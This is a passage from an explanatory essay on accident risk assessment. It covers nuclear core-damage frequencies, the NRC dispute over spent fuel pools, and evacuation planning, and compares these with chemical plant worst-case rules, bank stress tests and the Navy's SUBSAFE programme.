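| Core damage, Fukushima as three | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 5 | 2% |
| Core damage without Chernobyl | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 2 | 44% |
| Core damage, Fukushima as one accident | 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.05% |
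| Core damage without Chernobyl | 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 2 | 1% |
| Large release, Fukushima as one accident | 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 2 | 1% |
| Large release without Chernobyl | 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 1 | 14% |

A core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 fits the count reasonably well. The test assumes that accidents are independent, but Fukushima's three meltdowns had a common cause, so the second row does not contradict this frequency as strongly as it seems to. An average of 1 in 100,000 for the world's reactors is very hard to defend, even if Chernobyl is excluded.

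Three accidents are too few to estimate the frequency precisely. Three in 15,000 reactor-years is a frequency of 1 in 5,000, with a 90 percent range from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 1,900. Ending the count just after an accident also makes the frequency look higher. The world has since passed 20,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be 32 percent.

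The count also cannot show that an estimate for any particular plant is wrong. Suppose nine out of ten reactors each melt down once in 100,000 years on average, and the rest once in 1,000 years. The average for all reactors is then about one meltdown per 9,000 years of operation, and nearly all of that risk comes from the worst tenth. The owner of a good plant can therefore accept the worldwide record and still defend a much lower risk estimate, but has to show that the plant isn't one of the bad ones.

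Calculated frequencies are a weak basis for that argument. Lochbaum compared Wolf Creek in Kansas with Callaway in Missouri, which share the same standardised design. The owners' studies estimated that some events were 10 to 20 times as likely to damage the core at Callaway as at Wolf Creek. Watts Bar in Tennessee was first calculated to be about 13 times as likely to have an accident as its sister plant Sequoyah, but recalculation reduced this to twice as likely. Differences in equipment or operation might explain part of these gaps, but the large change from recalculation alone suggests that the analysts' choices mattered a great deal.

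Defenders of the calculated figures also argue that old accidents are a poor guide to current plants, because owners have fixed many of the weaknesses that caused those accidents. Sornette and colleagues found partial support for this in a database of 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009 that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. The rate of incidents fell by about 70 percent after Chernobyl, but the share that became very costly did not change detectably.

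In their data, the chance that an incident costs at least *S* dollars falls in proportion to 1/*S*^0.7, so incidents ten times as costly are only about five times as rare. A simple model of barriers failing one after another can produce this pattern. If each failure multiplies the damage by Λ and leads to the next with probability β, the exponent is

μ = ln(1/β) / ln Λ

If damage grows tenfold at each step, an exponent of 0.7 means that about one incident in five reaches the next step. Better maintenance can reduce the number of incidents without changing that fraction. This mechanism would fit the data, though many others also produce such curves.

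Sornette and colleagues conclude that PRA underestimates the frequency of accidents costing more than $1 billion by about a factor of 100. The comparison is rough because it matches losses at many kinds of nuclear facility, including lost production, with power-reactor curves that date back to the 1970s. A later study, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), used more than three times as many accidents as studies based only on the industry's official severity scale. The larger sample makes the statistics more reliable, but it still doesn't show how often a modern reactor will melt down.

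### Perrow, Downer and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents that nobody can foresee. In such systems, the parts interact in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see (interactive complexity), and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Extra safety devices may not help, because they add interactions. His main example was Three Mile Island, where a valve meant to protect the reactor let its coolant escape.

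But people had foreseen important parts of all three accidents. Davis-Besse's operators had dealt with a stuck valve, Soviet engineers had measured the power surge, and the owner of Fukushima had calculated a 15.7-metre wave. This suggests that organisations could avoid some of the accidents Perrow considers inevitable by acting on what their own staff know. Hindsight makes that look easier than it is, because the same organisations also receive many warnings that aren't followed by an accident. Perrow's general claim may still be right, but these accidents are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

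John Downer, also a sociologist, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that nobody can verify the extremely low failure rates that dangerous technologies need, because tests are too short and depend on assumptions that may be wrong. Before the 1975 study, according to Wellock, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff wanted any single accident scenario to have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million a year. Confirming this with 95 percent confidence would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident, or 75,000 years for 400 reactors. Downer thinks that airliners can reach very low failure rates because they fly so often, their designs change slowly and engineers have had many crashes to learn from. Reactors have none of these advantages to the same degree.

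In an earlier article, *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), Downer described how experts defend their methods after an accident. They may say that the assessment didn't fail, that the plant was unlike others, that somebody broke the rules, or that engineers have since fixed the problem. Any of these can be true, and the IAEA's group had good physical reasons for setting Chernobyl aside. But if analysts can excuse every accident, no accident can count against their estimates. They could avoid this by stating in advance which kinds of accident their figures cover.

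Many practitioners would accept much of Downer's argument about absolute numbers. Sornette and colleagues report that specialists have long regarded PRA less as a measure of the true risk than as a way to discuss safety and find improvements. Three Mile Island supports that use. Lochbaum quotes Robert Bernero of the NRC, who said in 1983 that the industry had concentrated on comparing risks with safety goals and neglected uses of PRA that "had anticipated a TMI-type event". But this defence of PRA doesn't justify using its risk estimate to show that a plant is safe enough.

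Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, rejects the model of accidents as chains of failures. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she argues that accidents often come from parts that work as intended but interact badly, and that treating an operator as a component with a failure rate hides the reasons for the operator's decisions. The operators at Davis-Besse turned off the emergency pumps because their procedure called for it when the gauge read high. The three researchers who gave this action a 30 percent chance of error admitted that the procedure may have been wrong. Asking why a competent operator might turn off the pumps could have led to a corrected procedure, which a better estimate of human error would not have done.

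Analysts can add such actions to an event tree once they have thought of them, as in the French calculation after Three Mile Island. Leveson's method is probably better for helping them identify a wrong procedure. But it doesn't estimate likelihoods, so an owner who can afford a new procedure or a higher sea wall, but not both, still needs an estimate of how often each would prevent an accident.

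## What accident simulations decide in nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators usually have to decide specific questions, such as whether a plant's owner must fix something or how far from the plant officials should plan for an evacuation. They seldom need to know the plant's exact risk. Accident simulations help answer these questions, but a calculated risk rarely settles one by itself.

### Ranking repairs

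The NRC's 1990 study of five plants shows how a PRA can rank repairs. At Surry, the mean core damage frequency from internal causes was 40 per million reactor-years, of which long blackouts accounted for 22. A repair that made these blackouts harmless would cut the frequency by 55 percent, while stopping reactor water from bursting into low-pressure pipes would cut it by only 4 percent. The ranking could change if the aim is to protect the public rather than the core, because the burst pipes let radioactive material bypass the containment.

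The NRC had already acted on earlier studies that identified blackouts as a risk. In 1988 it required every American plant to show that it could keep its core cool for a set time, often four or eight hours, without the grid or its emergency diesel generators.

### The safety goals

In 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical goals for the risk from a nuclear plant.

| Harm | Who is at risk | Goal | Yearly chance |
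|---|---|---|---|
| Early death from radiation | An average person within 1 mile | 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents | 5 in 10 million |
| Death from cancer | People within 10 miles | 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes | 2 in 1 million |

To compare a plant with the goals, analysts multiply the frequency of each accident scenario by the chance that it kills a person living nearby, then add up the results. For the long blackout at Peach Bottom, Bixler and colleagues put the yearly cancer risk at no more than about 1 in 100 million, or 1/200 of the goal. But the goal applies to the total risk from all accidents, so one scenario can be enough to show that a plant misses the goal but not that it meets it.

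Few PRAs estimate deaths, so the NRC often uses a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000 as substitutes.

Neither goal covers the loss of homes and land. An accident could displace millions of people and still be acceptable under both if it is rare and people leave in time. This omission mattered when the NRC had to decide what to do about used fuel.

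### Fuel in crowded pools

American plants keep used fuel in deep pools of water designed to hold it briefly before reprocessing. In *Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030*, Allison Macfarlane, then head of the NRC, explains that reprocessing failed in the 1970s and the government never opened a permanent repository. Owners packed the pools more tightly, often with four times as much fuel as planned. If an earthquake drained a pool, the hottest fuel could catch fire, and the pool has no containment around it. Owners can reduce the danger by moving fuel to air-cooled dry casks after about five years in water.

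Fukushima came close to a spent fuel pool fire. *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*, by von Hippel and Schoeppner, describes how water evaporated from Unit 4's pool for weeks while the plant's owner misjudged how much was left. Water leaking past a gate from the neighbouring reactor well helped to keep the fuel covered. If a fire had started on April 9, when the wind blew mostly out to sea, about 1.6 million people would have had to move. If it had started on March 19, when the wind blew toward Tokyo, the number would have been 35 million. The March 19 scenario is close to a worst case, because a fire could have started that early only if the pool had also leaked.

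After the accident, NRC staff simulated an earthquake at Peach Bottom's pool. Their report, *Spent Fuel Pool Safety and Consideration of Expedited Transfer* (2014), estimates that such an earthquake would occur once in 60,000 years and that the pool would have a 90 percent chance of not leaking. If the fuel did burn, Macfarlane reports, about 9,400 square miles of land would be unusable and 4 million people would be displaced for a long time. Removing the older fuel beforehand would make both figures about 50 times smaller. Much of the difference arises because hydrogen would probably explode and blow open the building over a crowded pool, whereas an intact building over a thinned pool would trap most of the cesium.

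The staff first compared the risk with the safety goals. They expected no early deaths, and the cancer risk was less than 1 percent of what the goals allow. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety agreed that both crowded and thinned pools met the goals by a wide margin. That is correct, but it means the test could not distinguish an accident that displaces 4 million people from one that displaces 80,000.

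### What a thinner pool is worth

The staff also compared costs and benefits. For 31 pools at reactors similar to Peach Bottom's, the NRC's *Correction Notice* (2013) puts the cost of thinning at about $52 million per pool, mostly for buying and loading casks.

The benefit is the average harm that thinning would prevent. In the NRC's main estimate, called the base case, a crowded pool releases radioactive material about 5.5 times per million years. Macfarlane puts the economic saving from having a thinned pool when that happens at roughly $100 billion. Over 25 years, with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year, this is worth

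5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year × $100 billion × 11.7 years ≈ $6.4 million

The factor is 11.7 rather than 25 because discounting makes later years count for less. The NRC's detailed calculation gives a similar figure, $5.35 million. Thinning would also prevent an average of 1,740 person-rem of radiation exposure (a person-rem is one person receiving 0.01 sieverts), which is worth $1.6 million when valued at $2,000 per person-rem and discounted. These two benefits total about $7 million, so thinning a pool costs $45 million more than it saves.

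The table shows how other assumptions change the result. The middle three rows combine the NRC's separate figures for health and property.

| Assumption | Benefit per pool | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| NRC base case | $7 million | −$45 million |
| A discount rate of 2% | $12 million | −$41 million |
| $4,000 per person-rem | $9 million | −$44 million |
| $4,000 per person-rem, with radiation doses beyond 50 miles included | $26 million | −$26 million |
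| NRC low estimate | $0.1 million | −$52 million |
| NRC high estimate | $73 million | +$21 million |

The high estimate assumes about 30 releases per million years. That frequency alone would raise the benefit from $7 million to only about $38 million, so the result also depends on the estimate's more pessimistic assumptions about the harm.

At the base-case frequency, thinning pays for itself if it saves about $800 billion per fire. Von Hippel and Schoeppner (2017), in *Economic Losses From a Fire in a Dense-Packed U.S. Spent Fuel Pool*, estimate savings of about $2 trillion by changing three assumptions. They include losses beyond 50 miles, use the contamination threshold for relocation that was applied after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and assume that cleaning the land takes at least four years. Their estimate makes the benefit about $130 million per pool. But if the NRC's low estimate of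 1.1 releases per million years is right, the benefit is only $26 million, even at $2 trillion per fire.

Whether thinning is worthwhile therefore depends on how often an earthquake drains a pool and how much of the damage the NRC counts. Scientists are uncertain about the earthquake risk. The NRC chose the 50-mile limit, which is hard to defend because counting people beyond it raises the radiation exposure prevented from 1,740 to 11,120 person-rem. Macfarlane noted that even in the base case, thinning became worthwhile at some plants if the NRC included harm beyond 50 miles and valued each person-rem prevented at $4,000 instead of $2,000. The NRC (2022) later revised the $2,000 figure, which dated from 1995.

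The dose limit for returning home also affects the result. The base case lets people return if their dose is below 2 rem in the first year and 500 millirem a year after that. If the limit is 500 millirem in every year, the radiation exposure prevented by thinning falls from 1,740 to 770 person-rem, because more people stay away and there is less exposure left to prevent. The stricter rule protects people better, but it makes the health benefit of a safer pool look smaller, and its extra cost is counted under property.

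The staff argued that their assumptions already favoured thinning. For example, they assumed that every earthquake in the analysis would cut the plant's AC power. They also pointed out that two large earthquakes in Japan had shaken 20 pools without any report of water leaking below the top of the fuel. But the calculation omitted terrorism. Macfarlane argued that nobody can estimate the probability of an attack the way engineers estimate the probability of an earthquake, and she wanted protection that would work whatever drained the pool. She also doubted that the industry could move so much fuel within the five years the staff had assumed.

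The commissioners voted 4–1 against requiring the transfer (Dillon, 2014, *NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks*). But the simulation had also shown that fuel is most likely to ignite in the first one to three months after it leaves the reactor. Spreading the hottest fuel among cooler fuel makes a fire less likely, so the commissioners told the staff to inform owners about a pattern that surrounds each hot fuel assembly with eight cooler ones (Bavol, 2014, *Staff Requirements*). Owners could adopt this pattern without buying thousands of casks.

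### Upgrades the NRC did require

American rules give the NRC two main ways to order an upgrade at an existing plant. It can decide that the plant needs the upgrade for "adequate protection" of the public, in which case the cost doesn't matter. Otherwise, the upgrade must improve safety substantially and be worth its cost.

After Fukushima, the NRC ordered portable equipment and more reliable containment vents as a matter of adequate protection, without a cost-benefit test. In 2013 it ordered vents that would also work after a core had melted, and justified them as worth the cost, partly with qualitative arguments such as the value of having several independent layers of protection. Macfarlane complained that the staff had not considered such arguments as thoroughly for spent fuel pools. She had a point, since a pool has fewer layers of protection than a reactor.

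The 2013 order also shows how simulations affect emergency procedures. Owners could avoid installing a second vent, from the upper part of the containment, if they had a reliable plan for pumping in water after the core melted. SOARCA had already shown that a wet containment floor has a protective effect, which was one reason to expect this to work. The order applies only to boiling-water reactors with two types of containment, including Peach Bottom's. Crews at those plants need instructions for an accident that the designers once excluded. But in 2015 the commissioners declined to make the industry's broader guidelines for severe accidents compulsory, and owners continued to maintain them voluntarily.

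### Comparisons and absolute numbers

The pool dispute helps explain why engineers trust comparisons more than absolute risks. The NRC's low and high estimates of the release frequency differ by a factor of 27, and its critics' estimate of the money saved per fire is about 20 times the agency's. Yet both sides estimate that thinning a pool would prevent about 98 percent of the harm. An error in the earthquake frequency affects crowded and thinned pools equally, so it cancels out when analysts compare the two.

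Errors don't always cancel when two risk estimates are compared, as the two conflicting sets of earthquake estimates for Surry showed. Comparing the risks from two pumps in one plant is usually more reliable than comparing the risk from a pump with the risk from an earthquake, because the pump estimates share more assumptions. Deciding whether to spend $52 million still requires an estimate of the absolute risk.

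This is partly why the NRC calls its approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". A risk-based regulator would decide using the calculated number alone. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that the NRC combines the numbers with engineering judgment. The agency had reason to be careful. In 1979 it had withdrawn its support for the summary of Rasmussen's study, a summary that made reactors look safer than the analysis could show. It endorsed wider use of PRA in 1995 and issued its main guide for changes to existing plants in 1998.

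Suppose an owner asks to keep a diesel generator out of service for 14 days during repairs instead of 3, and the PRA estimates that this would raise the core damage frequency from 20 to 20.6 per million reactor-years. The 1998 guide treats an increase of less than 1 per million as very small, so a risk-based regulator would approve the change. The NRC also asks whether the plant would still have enough independent barriers and safety margin, and expects the owner to monitor the results. It could refuse if the plant would depend on a single remaining generator for too long, because the 0.6 might be far too low if the PRA underestimates common-cause failures or omits a scenario.

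### How far to plan for an evacuation

The earliest American distance rule did not rely on simulated accidents. In the late 1940s, a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping people away from a reactor for a distance, in miles, of

0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

In Bartel's example, a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the government's plutonium site in Washington State, would need a 5-mile zone. A modern reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need a 17-mile zone. The rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, a very large and isolated site, because the zones extended beyond its edge.

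The current 10-mile zone for evacuation and sheltering comes from simulations. In 1978 a task force from the NRC and the EPA used the releases in Rasmussen's study to calculate how radiation doses would fall with distance in different weather. In most core melts, doses beyond 10 miles would be too low to require evacuation or shelter. In the worst melts, people farther away might still need protection, but life-threatening doses there would be unlikely. The task force expected that officials could extend a working 10-mile plan if necessary. It also recommended a 50-mile zone for controlling contaminated food and water.

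Small reactors contain less radioactive material, so a 10-mile zone may be larger than they need. Under a 2023 NRC rule, the owner of a small or advanced reactor can instead calculate where people might receive more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) within four days of an accident. If that area lies entirely within the site, the NRC doesn't require a dedicated plan for evacuating the neighbours. This is reasonable if the estimated source term is right, but a zone drawn from the estimate offers much less protection against mistakes in it than a fixed zone does. New designs also have little operating history to check the calculations against.

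### How much an owner must pay

Simulations have had less influence on liability limits. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited total compensation for an accident to $560 million. Private insurers would cover $60 million, which was the amount they were willing to offer, and the government would cover the other $500 million, an amount that was a political choice. WASH-740's worst case of $7 billion in damage helped to show why companies wanted protection from lawsuits, but the limit was only 8 percent of that figure.

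Reactor owners now share the cost of an accident through a joint fund, and the total available is about $16 billion. That is much less than the estimated $100 billion cost of a pool fire, calculated with the NRC's own method.

### Testing people with invented accidents

Even a good evacuation plan can fail if the people in charge lose track of what is happening. Regulators use exercises to look for such problems. In Britain, site licences require regular tests of emergency arrangements, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Torness* (2026) describes a yearly demonstration at a power station in Scotland. The operator devises an accident and its staff respond as if it were real, while inspectors watch. The inspectors judge the scenario as well as the response, because passing an easy exercise is weak evidence that staff could handle a real accident.

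Exercises often simulate accidents smaller than a meltdown. In an April 2026 exercise at Dungeness B in Kent, staff had to deal with a dropped fuel assembly outside normal working hours, when fewer people are on site. The simulated accident released contamination and carbon dioxide. The ONR's *Dungeness B* (2026) rates the response amber, one step below green.

An exercise in May 2026 at Dounreay, a former research reactor site in the north of Scotland, went worse. Staff had to respond to an imaginary fire in a radioactive area. ONR's inspection record, *Dounreay* (2026), says inspectors observed the incident control centre, a forward command post, and the places where crews contained the accident and recovered casualties. They concluded that the site had not shown that its control centre could manage everything happening at once. They told staff this straight afterwards and asked for a partial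 repeat focused on the control centre.

Accounts of the scenario conflict. Drawing on files released to the Scottish news site The Ferret, Edwards (2026) reports in *This Highland nuclear plant was told to repeat a 'botched' emergency exercise* that inspectors found the scenario not "sufficiently challenging" and parts of the exercise "ill-conceived and poorly executed". The published record describes the scenario as "realistic and sufficiently challenging". The record also gives two conflicting ratings, green at the top and amber in the text. In both accounts, the control centre failed its test, and Edwards reports that Dounreay had to run the exercise again.

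The inspectors still believed that the site would cope in a real emergency, because they found the other parts of the response adequate. Their confidence is questionable, since the control centre is supposed to coordinate those parts. The ONR's *Dounreay* (2025) reports that the site had passed its exercise a year earlier, so passing one exercise doesn't guarantee passing the next. ONR (2026) lists no enforcement notices at Dounreay between April and June.

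### New American rules

In the United States, the rules that govern all these uses are changing quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up reactor licensing. He set deadlines of 12 to 18 months for decisions and told the agency to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk. If the NRC stopped counting small doses, the calculated health benefit of many upgrades would shrink, and fewer of them would pass a cost-benefit test.

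The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) describes regulatory changes through the end of June. A new set of rules for advanced reactors, called Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. It is optional and open to any type of reactor, while the older rules were developed around water-cooled ones. On May 1, the NRC published a proposed rule for licensing very small reactors quickly and in large numbers. A broader proposal covers licensing, safety oversight and the choice of sites.

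Part 53 is meant to be risk-informed, so reviewers must be able to tell a good risk estimate from a bad one. The NRC reorganised in June 2026, and from October 2025 through that month it lost 357 employees and hired 72. Fewer people may still do good reviews faster if the designs are simple. But the NRC has less experience with the new designs, and mistakes in their probabilistic risk assessments will be harder to spot.

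The NRC's full-site PRA shows how long a thorough analysis can take. It covers the two older reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the site's used fuel. The NRC's January 2014 timeline scheduled the study for 2012 to 2016, so the commissioners decided about the pools without its results. Cooper and Kuritzky presented figures for the whole site in 2026, ten years after the planned finish. Because the study describes the plant as it was in 2012, its main results leave out the portable equipment that the NRC ordered after Fukushima.

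## Accident scenarios in other high-hazard fields

Nuclear analysts understand most of the physics of their accidents, have long records of pump and valve failures, and usually assume that nobody is trying to cause a meltdown. Other fields lack at least one of these advantages and have adapted the method accordingly. Chemical plant accidents are the most similar to nuclear ones, since the danger in both is a hazardous cloud drifting toward a town.

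### The American worst case

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires American plants that hold more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable chemicals to simulate a release. It defines the worst case as the failure of a single vessel or pipe whose harmful effects would reach the farthest. J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program*, a copy of the rule, says that if the chemical is a toxic gas, the owner must assume that everything in the vessel escapes within ten minutes. According to the version at CustomsMobile, the owner must also assume a wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, as on a calm night.

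A tank holding 100 tonnes of ammonia under pressure would therefore release 167 kilograms per second. The weather makes a large difference. In the plume formula used for iodine earlier, these conditions give a concentration one kilometre downwind about ten times as high as in the original example. (Real ammonia often forms a cold, heavy cloud that the formula doesn't describe.)

SCDHEC's *Accidental Releases Analyzing Worst Case Scenarios*, a summary by South Carolina's regulator, states that when estimating a worst-case release, owners may count only passive protection, such as a wall around the tank, and administrative limits, such as a rule against filling the tank completely. They may not count a sprinkler or an automatic valve. Quest Consultants' *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* objects that assuming a ten-minute release ignores the storage pressure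 and the size of the hole, which determine how fast a real tank empties. The objection is correct, but the simple rule gives neighbouring plants comparable results and leaves owners little room to argue for a smaller release.

The "worst case" can also be too mild. EPA says in *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels* that owners need not consider how one failed vessel might damage others. The owner of a site with ten 100-tonne tanks need only simulate the loss of one, even if a fire could burst several.

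Most owners must also simulate a more likely "alternative" release, in ordinary weather and with the sprinklers and valves working. They don't have to estimate the probability of either scenario. The results help fire services plan, and they determine how strict the plant's requirements are. A plant qualifies for the lightest set of requirements if its worst-case release would reach no homes or public places and it meets other conditions, such as a clean recent accident record.

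A separate American rule covers worst-case chemical spills into water. Johansson (2026) reports in *EPA Gives More Time for Facility Response Plans* that the EPA has moved the deadline for the response plans required under this rule from June 2027 to June 2030.

### How close people may live

The European Union's Seveso Directive, named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976, requires governments to consider major accidents when they decide what people may build near hazardous sites. It lets each country choose its own method. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes two approaches.

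French planners at the time drew zones from the consequences of chosen accidents. For ammonia, the inner zone ended where 30 minutes' exposure would kill 1 percent of people. Dutch planners used probabilities. A new plant could not expose anyone living nearby to a yearly risk of death above 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 for an existing plant. The Dutch also limited the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people:

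F ≤ 10⁻³ / N²

The limit allowed accidents killing at least 10 people no more than once in 100,000 years, and accidents killing at least 100 no more than once in 10 million years. The allowed frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be a hundred times as rare. Using the square was an explicit value judgment about how much worse large accidents are.

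France added probabilities to its planning system after an explosion at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse killed about 30 people in 2001.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Lauridsen and colleagues also tested how much such results depend on who does the analysis. Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams from regulators, consultancies and research institutes assessed the same ammonia store. They visited the site together, received the same documents and could question the staff. Each team then used its own methods to analyse accidents it had identified and 11 scenarios shared by all the teams.

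| Result | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a 10-inch pipe breaks, first attempt | 2 in 100 million | 4 in 10,000 | 20,000 |
| The same pipe, after the teams agreed on its length and hours of use | 8 in 10 million | 4.6 in 1 million | 6 |
| Yearly chance that a truck's loading arm breaks or comes loose, after the same exercise | 1.5 in 10 million | 2.1 in 1,000 | 14,000 |
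| Distance at which a burst pressurised tank would kill 1% of people | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
| The same for a burst ship's tank | 65 m | 10,000 m | 154 |
| Average distance at which the yearly risk of death falls to 1 in a million | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2 |
| Size of accident expected once in 100,000 years | 20 deaths | 2,000 deaths | 100 |

Much of the first disagreement arose simply because the teams had analysed different lengths of pipe, from 10 to 900 metres. The disagreement over the loading arm was harder to resolve. One team included the possibility that a truck would drive off while still connected or that workers would fasten the arm badly. It had no data on these errors, so it guessed, and the guesses accounted for most of its estimate. That estimate may be too high, but the other teams' estimates were lower partly because they left such errors out.

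Lauridsen and colleagues say that agreeing on the facts reduced the gaps between estimates to a factor of roughly 10 to 100, except for a ship's loading arm. But their table shows that estimates for a bursting truck tank still differed by a factor of about 3,000, and those for the loading arm by about 600.

The physical calculations differed partly because the teams lacked knowledge and partly because they interpreted the same terms differently. When liquid ammonia spills onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8 to 60 percent. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the large refrigerated tank, some teams assumed the whole tank vanished, others assumed the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid, and one assumed a hole in 40 percent of the roof.

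If a planner used the burst pressurised tank to draw a no-housing zone, one team's answer would close off 44 times as much land as another's. The zones based on a 1-in-a-million risk differed in area by only about a factor of four, but those based on a 1-in-100,000 risk differed much more, with average distances from 125 to 1,310 metres. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that probabilities make planning more reliable.

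The six teams that used probabilities agreed much more closely on rankings. In the first round, all of them ranked a bursting truck tank among the least likely accidents, and most ranked an accident at the ship's loading arm among the most likely. The seventh team counted the independent failures each accident required, a method that can badly mislead because it ignores how often each failure happens. Its ranking was nearly the opposite, because the truck tank accident required only one or two failures and the loading arm accident required four.

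An earlier European exercise on equipment reliability had found that each team's stated error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' results. A Monte Carlo analysis by a single team would also fail to capture that spread.

### Canvey Island

Britain's study of Canvey Island, in the Thames Estuary, tried to add up the danger from a whole industrial area, whereas the American worst case covers one vessel. Oil companies had permission to build two more refineries there, and residents objected. According to Hansard (1978), the parliamentary record, an MP who supported them told the Commons that a 1975 inquiry had recommended withdrawing permission for one refinery and studying all the risks together. He complained that the study then gave the government an excuse to delay the decision.

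The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published the study in 1978. It had hired the Safety and Reliability Directorate, a branch of the UK Atomic Energy Authority whose staff were trained on reactors, to do the work. According to Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979), when the decision came in 1979, the HSE saw no need to close any plant if the owners made the recommended improvements, and thought design changes could remove most of the extra risk from the new projects.

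Critics objected to both the method and the size of the risks. GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* says that a second report, in 1981, revised the method and estimated rather lower risks. Residents could not easily tell how much safer the island had become, because the analysts had changed their method. The list of improvements was probably more useful than either report's total risk estimate.

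Canvey still has two sites in Britain's highest hazard category, according to Castle Point Borough Council's *Major Industrial Accidents*. Each operator must write a safety report showing that it has taken all necessary measures to limit the risk to people and the environment.

### Bank stress tests

Banks have excellent data on ordinary loan losses but very little on financial crises, which are rare and seldom alike. Regulators therefore use scenarios much like the design-basis accident. Each year the US Federal Reserve devises a hypothetical severe recession, without saying how likely it is, and calculates how it would affect the largest banks. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell by 33 percent and commercial property prices fell by 30 percent. The Federal Reserve calculated that the 22 banks tested would lose a combined total of more than $550 billion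 and that all would stay above the minimum capital requirement.

The result helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. Suppose a bank has $120 billion of capital and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, for a capital ratio of 12 percent. If the scenario costs it $30 billion, the ratio falls to 9 percent. The Federal Reserve adds that 3-point drop to a basic minimum of 4.5 percent, along with a year of planned dividends. If the dividends equal 0.5 percent of those assets, the bank must hold at least 8 percent, and the very largest banks must hold more. A bank with riskier loans loses more in the scenario and needs more capital, although nobody has estimated the chance of either outcome.

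The choice of scenario is again the weak point. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money out of fear. The bank was not yet subject to the stress test, but passing the 2022 version would have shown little about its ability to withstand rising rates, because short-term rates stayed near zero in that scenario.

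Banks can also prepare for a stress test. A bank that knew next year's scenario could sell assets that would do badly in it and buy equally risky ones that would not. The Federal Reserve has usually announced the scenario only after the date of its snapshot of the banks' assets. In October 2025 it proposed consulting the public on its models and scenarios in advance. That would expose mistakes but also make the test easier to prepare for.

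### Submarines and SUBSAFE

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme goes further in rejecting probabilities. The Navy created it after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew then could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface. Before the dive, a shipyard had tested some of the *Thresher*'s joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent of them below standard.

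The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme covers one type of accident, flooding from which a submarine cannot recover. For every part that keeps the sea out or helps the submarine surface, the builder needs "objective quality evidence", facts that someone else can check, such as a measurement, a test result or a record of which metal went into a valve. If the evidence for a part is missing, the Navy doesn't certify the submarine until someone resolves the gap. An estimate that the part has a 1-in-a-million chance of failing doesn't count as evidence, because nobody can verify it. Leveson, who treats SUBSAFE as a model in *Engineering a Safer World*, approves of this rule.

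The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has since lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The improvement is far too large to be luck, though better designs and training probably explain part of it.

This approach works because the requirement is narrow and engineers can inspect every joint. It doesn't help the Navy decide whether to spend its next million dollars on valves or navigation, and SUBSAFE certification doesn't stop a crew from hitting an underwater mountain, as the *San Francisco* did in 2005. Touzet and colleagues found that submarine operations as a whole use both fixed requirements and probabilities, which is consistent with keeping probabilities out of SUBSAFE certification.

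### Opponents who adapt

Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for the weakest point in a new defense. Suppose a site has two entrances, and intruders succeed 20 percent of the time at the front and 15 percent at the back. Nine out of ten try the front, so their overall success rate is 19.5 percent. The owner then strengthens the front so that only 1 percent of attempts there succeed.

If intruders keep choosing as before, the success rate becomes

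0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%

That would be an 88 percent reduction if the intruders kept choosing entrances at the same rates as before. If they all switch to the back entrance, the rate is 15 percent, a reduction of only 23 percent. The first estimate uses accurate failure rates for the doors but wrongly treats the intruders' choice as another fixed rate. The same mistake can also make a defence look less effective than it is, because a visibly strong one may persuade some people not to try at all.

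Attackers can also cause common-cause failures on purpose. A saboteur who can reach one backup generator can probably reach the other.

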